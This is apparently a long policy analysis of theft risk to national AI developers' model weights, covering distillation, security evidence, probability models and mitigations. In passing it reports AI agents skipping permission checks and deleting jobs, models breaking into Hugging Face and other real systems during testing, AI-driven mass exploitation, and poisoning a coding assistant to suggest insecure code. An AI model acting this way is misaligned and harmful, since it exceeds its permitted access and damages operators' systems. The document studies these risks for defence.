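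The agencies say distillation lets the companies develop models much faster and at lower cost, but their summary gives no figure for the savings. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's paper says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware. The $5.6 million figure is therefore little help in estimating how much distillation saved.

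The summary includes no reply from the six companies or the Chinese government. The models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include two that came out later that year, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became available around June 9, 2026, going by Raschka's figures, and was offline from June 12 to July 1. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights by July 27. Fable 5 was publicly available for about four weeks at most before that deadline, so its answers probably went into only the last stages of training. If the accusation is true, distillation can be useful within weeks.

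Distillation makes stealing a national model even less attractive, since a company willing to break the rules can copy abilities from Claude or GPT instead. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. To get a model that a laboratory keeps on its own network, a thief has to break in or recruit an insider.

### Data and specialised abilities

The sceptic's argument about general ability doesn't cover unpublished information. A national developer may hold medical records, ministry files, or logs of attacks on power companies and banks like those collected for the Naver-led cybersecurity models. No free model can replace these, and they are valuable however good the developer's own model is, because a thief could read them or use them to train Kimi further.

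Good free models make some thefts more worthwhile. A few years ago, someone who stole a specialised dataset also needed a capable model to train on it. Now they can download one for free, so the data may be the only thing they lack.

A specialised model can also be worth stealing even if its general score is poor. Open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in most other work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. A closed national model built for hacking could be better at it than every open-weight model, even if it were behind Kimi in everything else.

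In biology and nuclear work, the training data largely determines how much a thief gains. A model tuned on published papers probably adds little to what a frontier model can already provide. One trained on a weapons laboratory's simulations or unpublished experiments with dangerous viruses could give answers that no public model can. The thief would still need laboratories and materials, so these models are most useful to states that already have a weapons programme and want to save time.

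Developers often keep a copy of a model from before they trained it to refuse dangerous requests, partly to test what it can do. But anyone with Kimi's weights can train the refusals out of it, so a thief would gain nothing from an unrestricted copy of a general model weaker than Kimi. An unrestricted copy is valuable when the model has rare abilities, as with the attack model that Naver's consortium plans, or when it belongs to a frontier company whose public version is tightly restricted.

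### Stolen know-how

Thieves may also want the methods used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. The RAND report, published in July, draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts.

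A stolen method takes longer to benefit a thief than stolen weights do, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. Anyone who had stolen this technique before it was published could have made each of their own models more useful.

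The value of a stolen training method depends heavily on who receives it. The method is of little use without chips, data and engineers, though a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret method that halves the computing power would give a developer able to use it roughly eight months of ordinary progress.

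Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because someone can pass on an idea just by describing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, learning them from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

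The report proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights.

| Level | What protecting a method requires |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Good ordinary security, with few restrictions on daily work |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, divided networks and checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication |

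The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. A developer can protect its weights and its methods at different levels, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which methods deserve protection.

ISL4 would defeat the purpose of most national developers' projects, because their researchers are supposed to publish papers, visit other institutions and train students. These developers also tend to have fewer secrets than a frontier company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the Swiss consortium released its model's weights, data and training code. Such openness is unusual. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Many developers of open-weight models therefore still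 have secrets, and a small team with few chips may have found ways to save computing power that a richer rival would like to know. The training code that thieves claimed to have taken from Mistral could have contained such methods.

### Frontier weights on site, and sabotage

Some government sites hold a frontier company's weights as well as their own. A thief could gain far more from the company's weights than from a typical national model. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 62 on version 5 of the index, 16 points above Kimi. A stolen copy would also run without OpenAI's monitoring or account bans.

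The advantage does not last long unless the host keeps installing newer models. Los Alamos put OpenAI's o3 on its Venado supercomputer in 2025, and Kimi now scores higher than every closed model publicly available before September 2026. A thief who wants general ability would do better to download Kimi than to steal an unmodified copy of o3. A thief could still gain more by stealing a version that the laboratory had trained on weapons data, or a company's unreleased model. Raschka's 93-day figure is based only on models that the public can use, and the companies may have reached the same scores privately much earlier.

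An intruder may also want to change a model. Someone who tampers with the training data could make a public service give wrong answers on a chosen subject, or make a coding assistant suggest insecure code. This can work even with a weak model if people rely on it, and a national model is likely to be used in ministries, schools and hospitals. The intruder might later gain access to those users' systems. Intruders can also use keys and passwords from a developer's network to break into other systems, as they did in the supercomputer break-ins of 2020.

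### Three groups of targets

These possibilities divide the targets into three groups. The groups are based on what a site holds at a given time, so one institute can be in more than one. For example, it might publish its main model and also keep a version tuned on a ministry's files.

| Target | What a rival state would want | What a criminal would want | What a less advanced state would want |
|---|---|---|---|
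| Models already public, such as Apertus | A chance to tamper with the next version; any unpublished methods | Computing power, passwords and personal data | Very little, since it can download the model |
| Specialised or data-rich models, such as the planned Naver models before release | Secrets in the data; abilities in hacking or weapons work | Data to sell or hold to ransom; a hacking tool | Abilities it lacks the data or experts to develop |
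| Sites that host frontier weights, such as a government laboratory with a current company model | A copy to use without supervision, study and adapt | Something to sell to a state or use for blackmail | A powerful model that no foreign supplier can switch off |

A rival state with strong AI companies has the least use for a general national model. It would gain the most from rare data and methods, because it has the people and chips to use them. A less advanced state might want a working frontier model more, but getting the hardware to run one can be a serious obstacle. Kimi takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so just holding it in memory requires around 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Frontier models may need as many or more.

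Criminals would find it hard to make money from frontier weights directly. If they sold access to a stolen model, the original developer could probably recognise it, and few customers would trust the service. Ransom or a private sale would be easier. For most sites in the first group, criminals are still the most likely intruders, because they can easily sell passwords and computing power however good the model is.

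The developer's decisions can move a site from one group to another. Publishing a model's weights moves that model into the first group. Training a public model on confidential records creates a version in the second, even if the weights barely change. Installing a company's latest model puts a site in the third, and the site gradually leaves that group if the model is left to age.

How much a thief would gain from a model also depends on what other developers release. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), the best open-weight models available before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4 came from DeepSeek and Z.ai and scored 32 on version 5 of the index. A secret national model with a score of 40 would have been better than any free model on November 3 and clearly worse than Kimi a day later. Kimi's release would have removed most of the reason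 to steal it, without any action by its owner.

The opposite could happen if the supply of strong free models slows. EconoTimes reports that US limits on advanced computing could push Z.AI's next model into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Closed models would then keep their advantage longer, making a national developer with a good unreleased model a more attractive target.

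## What public evidence shows about each developer's security

A thief's chances also depend on how well a developer protects its models. Outsiders usually have to judge this from incomplete evidence, some from inspectors who tested the developer's networks and some from the developer's own website.

### How much each kind of evidence proves

An independent audit provides the strongest evidence of a developer's security, because auditors can test things the developer would prefer not to discuss. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strictest system they outline for AI combines audits, in-person inspections, incident reports and government attempts to break in. They expect it to achieve more security than industry certification or self-regulation,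 though this is a judgement about proposals rather than a measurement. An audit covers only the systems the auditors tested, at the time they tested them.

Access to private material can change an outsider's conclusion. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw non-public information about Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The review did not cover weight security, but a developer's account of its own security could have similar gaps.

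Official investigations after a break-in can be as thorough as audits. They rank slightly lower as evidence of current security because they describe the past, and they happen only if somebody notices the intruder.

Laws, licences and contracts show what a developer must do, but not whether it complies. For example, some US laboratory sites were still using federal security controls that NIST had withdrawn years earlier.

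A developer's own security documents can be detailed, but the developer chooses what to include. Admissions of weakness are more believable than claims of strength, since a company has little reason to invent weaknesses.

A certificate such as ISO 27001 means that an outside auditor has checked how an organisation manages information security. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers, and the detailed findings normally stay private. A certificate for a company's customer service systems would not be evidence about the security of its training cluster. A certificate that clearly covered the machines holding the weights could be better evidence than the company's own description.

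Silence proves nothing either way. A silent developer may have poor security, or it may share its audits privately with funders and customers.

### Six national developers compared

| Developer | Best public evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national laboratories | Yearly independent evaluations, partly published | Serious weaknesses on some unclassified networks | Which sites have them, and how well those sites protect weights |
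| SK Telecom, South Korea | A government investigation | Very poor detection of intruders until 2025 | The security of its AI systems, and whether its repairs work |
| Mistral, France | Its own statements after the theft of code in May 2026 | Intruders entered its code-management system | Independent confirmation that they reached nothing more valuable |
| Apertus team and CSCS, Switzerland | The centre's announcement of its 2020 break-in, and a legal duty to report attacks | Intruders got into the centre's earlier machines | Who can copy an unreleased checkpoint on Alps |
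| LUMI, Finland, a supercomputer of the EU's EuroHPC programme | Its instructions for users | User groups control access to each project's files | Whether that separation would stop an intruder with administrator rights |
| G42, United Arab Emirates | Conditions on its purchases of US chips, and its own safety policy | US officials have some influence over its security | The exact conditions, and whether they protect weights |

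There is too little evidence to rank the last three against one another. Since April 2025, Swiss law has required universities and operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity office within 24 hours. These reports give officials better information but do not have to be made public. The open release of Apertus lets anyone study the finished model, but not how well the team protected it during training.

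G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, builds AI models and data centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. The department said it would monitor compliance, but its announcement did not list the requirements. US officials mainly worry that China could obtain such exported chips or use them remotely. Guarding buildings and checking customers would also make it harder to steal weights stored in the data centres, but accounting for every chip would not by itself prevent someone from stealing a model over the network.

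METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published such policies, including G42 and Naver but not Mistral or SK Telecom. The list predates 2026 revisions to some of the policies. The policies describe how companies plan to manage risks, and most of the commitments are voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues point out. G42's published policy is therefore weak evidence that its security is better than Mistral's.

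### How the leading companies protect their weights

Calling national developers' security weak requires a comparison. The obvious choices are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the top three companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index grades six areas of safety and governance but not weight security, so a high grade does not show that a company's models are hard to steal.

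Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten notable security controls. They include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a second employee's approval for access to weights, physical security keys, and a ban on unapproved software on staff devices. Privileged users of Anthropic's cloud systems must log in again every hour. Several of these controls would have made the break-ins at AIST and the Australian National University harder.

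Anthropic does not claim that the controls would stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. That definition covers the employees best placed to steal a model, even if they are unsophisticated. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders, so Anthropic's stated goal appears to fall short of SL3 on this point.

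*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, notes that Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell which controls have known limits. Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as it makes distillation harder, because stealing the weights would be one of the few remaining ways to use its models without safeguards.

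Anthropic's safety roadmap aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. After early discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had given physical security less attention.

The other two companies' policies are less informative about current protection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do, but these levels are goals and don't show how well the company protects its weights today. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes its security measures in general terms.

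### What outsiders think of those protections

Outside assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly consistent. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story from December 4. Two people familiar with the assessments told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said neither had fully reached it.

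Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation because outsiders cannot see many of the measures in RAND's scale. But the result fits Anthropic's own list of attackers it cannot stop. It also fits a May 2025 estimate in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) that most frontier companies were between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online policy article, likewise puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. None of these estimates comes with a published inspection, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

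### The companies' lapses in 2026

Because of a packaging error, Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database. The leak exposed proprietary technology and internal plans, but Claude Code uses the company's models and does not contain their weights.

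The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview was more worrying because Anthropic had restricted the model over its hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the limited release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group also used information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where to find the model. Anthropic told reporters it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems (The Next Web).

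In its August report, Anthropic described contractors at data-labelling companies who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This may be the same episode that Bloomberg reported, since Bloomberg published its story exactly two weeks after April 7. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, ended the access within 90 minutes and found that nobody had taken weights.

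The episode is evidence of weak control over partners and poor detection, but not of a failure in Anthropic's controls on weights, because the contractors could send questions to the model but could not copy it. Meta and Mistral had also lost control of models through people outside the company.

In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to the same commentary on the August report, the company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, so staff discovered the problem from the damage. A thief who only copied files would not have left such damage for staff to notice.

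Models also reached systems they should not have. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during internal testing in July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after a test environment run by another company was wrongly connected to the internet. These were containment failures rather than weight thefts, but an unnoticed internet connection can also give a thief a way to send files out.

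### Whether national developers are weaker

The leading companies are probably better protected against ordinary criminals than most universities and public institutes. Anthropic has controls against stolen passwords and large transfers, while intruders at AIST got into email accounts by guessing passwords. Few academic centres could restrict their users as tightly as a company can its staff.

Public evidence does not establish a large difference between developers in how well they can protect their weights against capable states. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot reliably stop such attackers and thinks no other frontier developer can. A company may be able to make theft slower and more expensive, which has some value, but the attackers may still succeed.

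The claim is probably wrong for models on the US weapons laboratories' classified networks, because those laboratories have isolated networks and cleared staff, while Anthropic is still testing isolated environments. This reasoning does not apply to the laboratories' unclassified systems. The term "national developer" covers too many kinds of institution for one judgment to fit them all.

### Why the audited developer looks worst

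The US laboratories look bad in the table largely because inspectors test some of their sites every year and publish part of what they find. Suppose two developers each have 100 serious flaws. Inspectors test only one of them, find 60 flaws and publish that number, and the developer fixes 50. The public records then show 60 flaws at the inspected developer and none at the other, although the first now has 50 left and the second still has 100.

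It makes more sense to assume that an unexamined developer resembles similar ones that have been examined than to assume it has no problems because it has published none. KPMG rated six Department of Energy sites and found none effective at preventing exfiltration. If those sites were a random sample, up to about 39 percent of all such sites could be effective, at the 95 percent confidence level. The sample was not random, and a foreign university differs from a US laboratory, so this is only a rough starting point.

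Faisal's article cites Anthropic's admission that it cannot stop state attackers as evidence that the company is highly vulnerable. The article leaves Google DeepMind out of its account of the assessments, but that is no reason to think DeepMind's weights are safer. If ministries choose suppliers by counting known weaknesses, they will reward developers that do less to find them.

### The EU's Code of Practice

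The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter must decide which attackers their defences should stop, including outside criminals and insiders. They must then protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The code calls for a register of every place that stores unreleased weights, strict access controls, encryption in storage and transit, and regular security testing. METR (2025) wrote a sample policy based on the chapter, with sections on serious incidents, record keeping and public documentation.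 The detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office, so a developer could comply fully without outsiders learning much about its security.

Many national models fall below the threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenEuroLLM would have to train its 9-billion-parameter Prelude on about 185 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The EU can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The Act excludes models built solely for scientific research and systems used only for defence or national security. It covers South Korean and Gulf developers only if they offer their models in the EU.

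Mistral has signed the code, and its Large 4 model, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, would pass the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens of training. But the code's security commitment ends once the developer publishes the weights. It also exempts any model less capable than one that is already free to download. Now that Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro, that exemption could cover nearly every general-purpose national model, including unreleased ones. That is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, but the code offers little help if a developer claims the exemption for a model with rare abilities or confidential training data.

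### The most useful disclosures

A developer could tell outsiders a good deal without publishing a map of its network. Four facts would be especially useful:

- how many people can copy the unreleased weights, and how many copies exist
- how long it would take to send out a complete model at the highest speed the network allows
- when outsiders last tried to break in, whether they reached the weights, and how long staff took to notice
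- whom the developer must tell if it loses weights, and how quickly

The result of a break-in test would be the most valuable, because the developer could get the other three wrong without knowing it. The testers would need real access and the freedom to report unwelcome results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside assessors access to internal models and confidential information. That exercise covered the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, but it suggests competing companies can accept outside scrutiny. A ministry that pays for a model could require a similar test of weight security and publish the main results after the developer has had time to fix the flaws.

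## How much each new developer adds to the total risk of theft

Even if a developer disclosed everything, outsiders would learn only about that developer's own risk. A government deciding whether to pay for another national model also needs to know how much one more site would add to the total risk of theft.

### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose a site has a probability p of losing its weights to a thief in a given year, so that the probability of keeping them is 1 − p. If the sites' risks are independent, a theft at one makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that every site keeps its weights is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the probability of at least one theft is the remainder:

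P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In an illustration with invented figures, one leading lab has a 5 percent risk of theft per year and nine national developers have a 20 percent risk each. The chance that all ten avoid theft in a given year is 0.95 × 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 87 percent.

The total risk of theft depends heavily on the 20 percent figure for yearly risk. The known break-ins at public research institutes are consistent with a yearly risk of 0.6, 6 or 20 percent, depending on the assumptions. With those figures for the nine developers, the total risk is 10, 46 or 87 percent. Even the lowest estimates may be too high, because an intruder who breaks into an institute still has to reach the weights.

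Each further site also adds less to the probability of at least one theft than the one before. The first national developer raises it from 5 to 24 percent, while the ninth raises it only from 84 to 87. The average number of thefts per year, however, grows by 0.2 with each new developer and reaches 1.85 with all ten. The probability of at least one theft is the better measure when the sites hold copies of the same model, because the first theft does most of the damage. The average is more informative when each site holds something different.

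### What the thief wants and how often they can try

The 87 percent figure depends on the assumptions that every theft is equally serious and that thieves attack all ten sites. Changing either assumption changes the figure greatly.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of a theft that matters |
|---|---|
| All ten models are worth stealing, and thieves attack every site | 87% |
| The nine national models are worth nothing to a thief | 5% |
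| As above, but one national developer also hosts a copy of the leading model | 24% |
| All ten models are equally valuable, and the thief can mount only one campaign | 20% |

The 5 percent case is the closest to reality for most general-purpose national models, since a thief can download something better. Even a national developer with very poor security adds almost nothing to the risk if its model has no value to a thief. But if that developer hosts the leading model, a thief can steal it there instead of from the leading lab, and the chance of the model being stolen rises almost fivefold even though the lab's own defences are no weaker.

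In the last case, a sensible thief picks one of the weaker sites and succeeds 20 percent of the time. A single weaker site raises the risk from 5 to 20 percent, and the other eight add nothing. But a thief who can try again after a failure benefits from having more targets. The chance of at least one success is 36 percent with attacks on two different weak sites, 49 percent with three and 67 percent with five. The harm from extra sites therefore depends on how many attacks a thief can carry out.

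### Flaws in shared software

Developers' risks of theft are correlated because they use much of the same software. When someone finds a flaw in a common product, every site that runs it becomes vulnerable at the same time.

A campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools, universities and companies use to manage printing, shows how quickly attackers can exploit newly disclosed flaws. PaperCut's maker published a security advisory on August 27, 2026. Four days later, according to GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, a probably Russian-speaking attacker began preparing to exploit the flaws with AI. By September 2, hundreds of AI agents had broken into at least 440 systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Of those systems, 204 were in the education sector, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are too.

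The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker had not yet followed up on most of the break-ins. A print server would not normally hold model weights, and the old server that intruders used as a base at the Australian National University did not hold any either.

Now suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that a shared flaw leads to theft from all nine national developers, and an 11 percent chance that each loses its weights through a weakness of its own. Each developer's total risk is still 20 percent, so the average number of thefts stays the same. The chance of at least one theft among the ten sites falls from 87 to 70 percent, because more of the thefts happen in the same years. But the chance that all nine national developers lose their weights in one year rises from about one in two million to 10 percent.

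A break-in at one site can raise the risk at others if the attackers steal credentials that work elsewhere. In 2020, attackers used keys stolen from one supercomputing centre to get into accounts at the next. A victim can lower that risk by warning other sites quickly, as one centre did when it warned Bath.

### Whether fewer projects would be safer

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question whether merging projects is the obvious answer if extra sites add risk. Their rough note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

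Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail. It would also have more money for protection than any of the separate projects, and probably better access to government security services. But the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could get in, grows with the size of a project as well as the number of projects, because additional staff and buildings add points of entry. A merged project much bigger than the old ones combined could therefore be more exposed than they were.

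A single project might also provoke larger attacks, because a rival would have more to gain from it and more to fear. The attacks might begin earlier, leaving less time to prepare. The US government could also provide or require strong security at several projects, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to comply. Hadshar and Davidson expect one project's weights to be harder to steal but think thieves would try harder, and they cannot say which effect is larger. They think merging projects is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has more skill and would have more reason to try. They prefer several projects overall, mainly because of the danger of concentrating power rather than for security reasons.

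One reply is that the risk of theft depends on the weakest site. If ten sites hold equally valuable models, money spent on the strongest nine does not help while the tenth stays easy to enter. In the invented example, a thief who can mount only one campaign has a 20 percent chance of success against ten separate projects. Against a merged project as secure as the leading lab, the chance would be 5 percent before counting any extra attacks the merger provoked. Those attacks would have to more than quadruple the risk for the merger to make theft more likely. If thieves could attack all ten sites, the merged project's risk would have to exceed 87 percent.

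This reply is strong when the projects hold comparable models, as the leading AGI companies roughly do, but it is weak for most national developers. Merging nine projects whose models are not worth stealing does not reduce any serious risk, and it could produce one model good enough to attract thieves.

More projects increase the risk that someone will leak weights or talk about methods only if they increase the total number of people with access. By the same formula, if each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year (another invented figure), a group of 20 has a 2 percent chance of at least one leak and a group of 200 has an 18 percent chance. Ten projects with 20 people each have the same total risk as one project with 200. Merging projects reduces the risk only if some people give up their access, so a consortium in which every partner can still read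 the checkpoints does little to reduce it.

Hadshar and Davidson's argument about size requires the merged project to be much larger than its parts combined. With the same total staff and budget, a merged project would need to check one set of software instead of several, so its attack surface should shrink. A merger could produce a much larger project if the United States combined its leading companies to compete with China, but this seems less likely for national developers, whose governments would probably merge them to save money.

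Earlier attacks could be less harmful, since the thief would get a less capable model. But thieves who got in early might keep their access, as the intruders at SK Telecom did for more than three years.

### AI-aided hacking in 2026

AI makes each break-in attempt cheaper, so it is becoming less realistic to assume that a thief can afford only one campaign. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

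Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a simulated network. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, trying all ten sites in the example would cost about $500. A real attack would be harder, because nobody was watching the simulated network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the model this way.

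Those safeguards protect against misuse only until open-weight models catch up. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model for hacking was four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months for models released in early and mid-2025. If that gap holds, by about the middle of 2027 anyone may be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

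Attackers already use weaker models successfully. The PaperCut attacker used one from DeepSeek, and its agents entered 11 organisations in the campaign's first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. In late September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, but attacks had not yet risen to match the record number of software fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

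Sites that install updates slowly are most at risk. In October, the credit rating company Moody's reported that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The PaperCut campaign ended six days after the advisory. An organisation that took the median time to install the fix would have been vulnerable throughout the campaign and for 81 days afterwards.

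Research supercomputers can take even longer to patch. Bath updated its machine about once a year, so the average flaw would remain open for six months after a fix came out. Attackers may not need to wait for the advisory. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw before the fix was public, knowing only roughly what the flaw was.

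NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the day of the Zero Energy results, told all organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Exposing less is easier for a supercomputing centre, because it can take a status page or an old server offline without stopping anyone's calculations.

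AI will probably raise the risk of theft unevenly across sites. Suppose it doubles the risk at each of the nine weaker sites, from 20 to 40 percent, but raises the leading lab's only from 5 to 6 percent. If a weaker site hosts a copy of the leading model, the chance that the model is stolen rises from 24 to 44 percent, and almost all of that increase comes from the host's higher risk.

The NCSC's findings give some reason not to assume the worst. It said that the attacks it had seen exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It also said that the tools made a lot of noise on the network, so a developer with good monitoring could detect them easily. But AIST and SK Telecom overlooked much quieter intruders for months or years, and future tools may be quieter too.

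### Fewer hosting sites

The example suggests limiting the number of places that hold the most valuable models. Adding three hosts, each with a 20 percent risk of theft, would raise the chance of the leading model being stolen from 5 to 51 percent. Removing them would bring it back to 5 percent, even with no improvement in security elsewhere.

The added risk depends on the host, however. A copy on a weapons laboratory's isolated network might have a 1 percent risk of theft, which would raise the total only from 5 to about 6 percent. A sensible policy would therefore limit hosting to sites at least as secure as the model's developer, and have everyone else use the model over a network. Some ministries will object because they want a model that no foreign supplier can switch off. An open-weight model would give them that without creating anything new to steal, though it would perform less well.

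### Minimum standards tied to funding

A government that pays for a model can make security a condition of the grant, but standards alone cannot make many valuable targets as safe as one. If all ten models were worth stealing, halving the risk at each of the nine national developers would reduce the chance of at least one theft from 87 to 63 percent, a real improvement that still leaves a theft more likely than not. To bring the nine developers' combined risk down to the leading lab's 5 percent, each would need a risk below 0.6 percent, about a ninth of the leading lab's.

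Security conditions on funding are more useful for stopping the easiest thefts. Requiring sites to install urgent fixes within days and store unreleased weights separately would make cheap automated attacks less likely to succeed. The conditions should depend on what a site holds, because a team that publishes everything needs protection against tampering more than secrecy. The funder should also pay for the work, because a university with a fixed grant may otherwise resist the requirements, as some US laboratory contractors have.

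### Shared secure facilities

Several countries could build one well-protected data centre and train their models there. If the nine national models moved into a facility with a 5 percent annual risk of theft, and a successful thief took all of them, the average loss would fall from 1.8 models a year to 0.45. The facility would reduce the average loss as long as its annual risk stayed below 20 percent. But a single theft would take all nine models, and keeping them in one building would attract more attackers, as Hadshar and Davidson warn about a single project.

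The partners would also have to trust the building's operator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses "mutually trusted" data centres, which every party believes are secure enough not to leak its sensitive information. Their purpose is to let countries check each other's compliance with AI treaties, but the engineering problem is similar. Scher and Thiergart think strong security that keeps weights from leaving a data centre is promising. They list trusted facilities among the projects that must start early, because most of the mechanisms they study need years of research.

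This is probably too much effort for ordinary national models, which their developers will soon publish. The case is better for small countries that want to train models on health records or attack data and cannot afford their own secure site. They would still have to decide whose laws apply to the building, and a government that wanted its own model to avoid depending on other countries may dislike storing it abroad.

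### Splitting the encrypted weights

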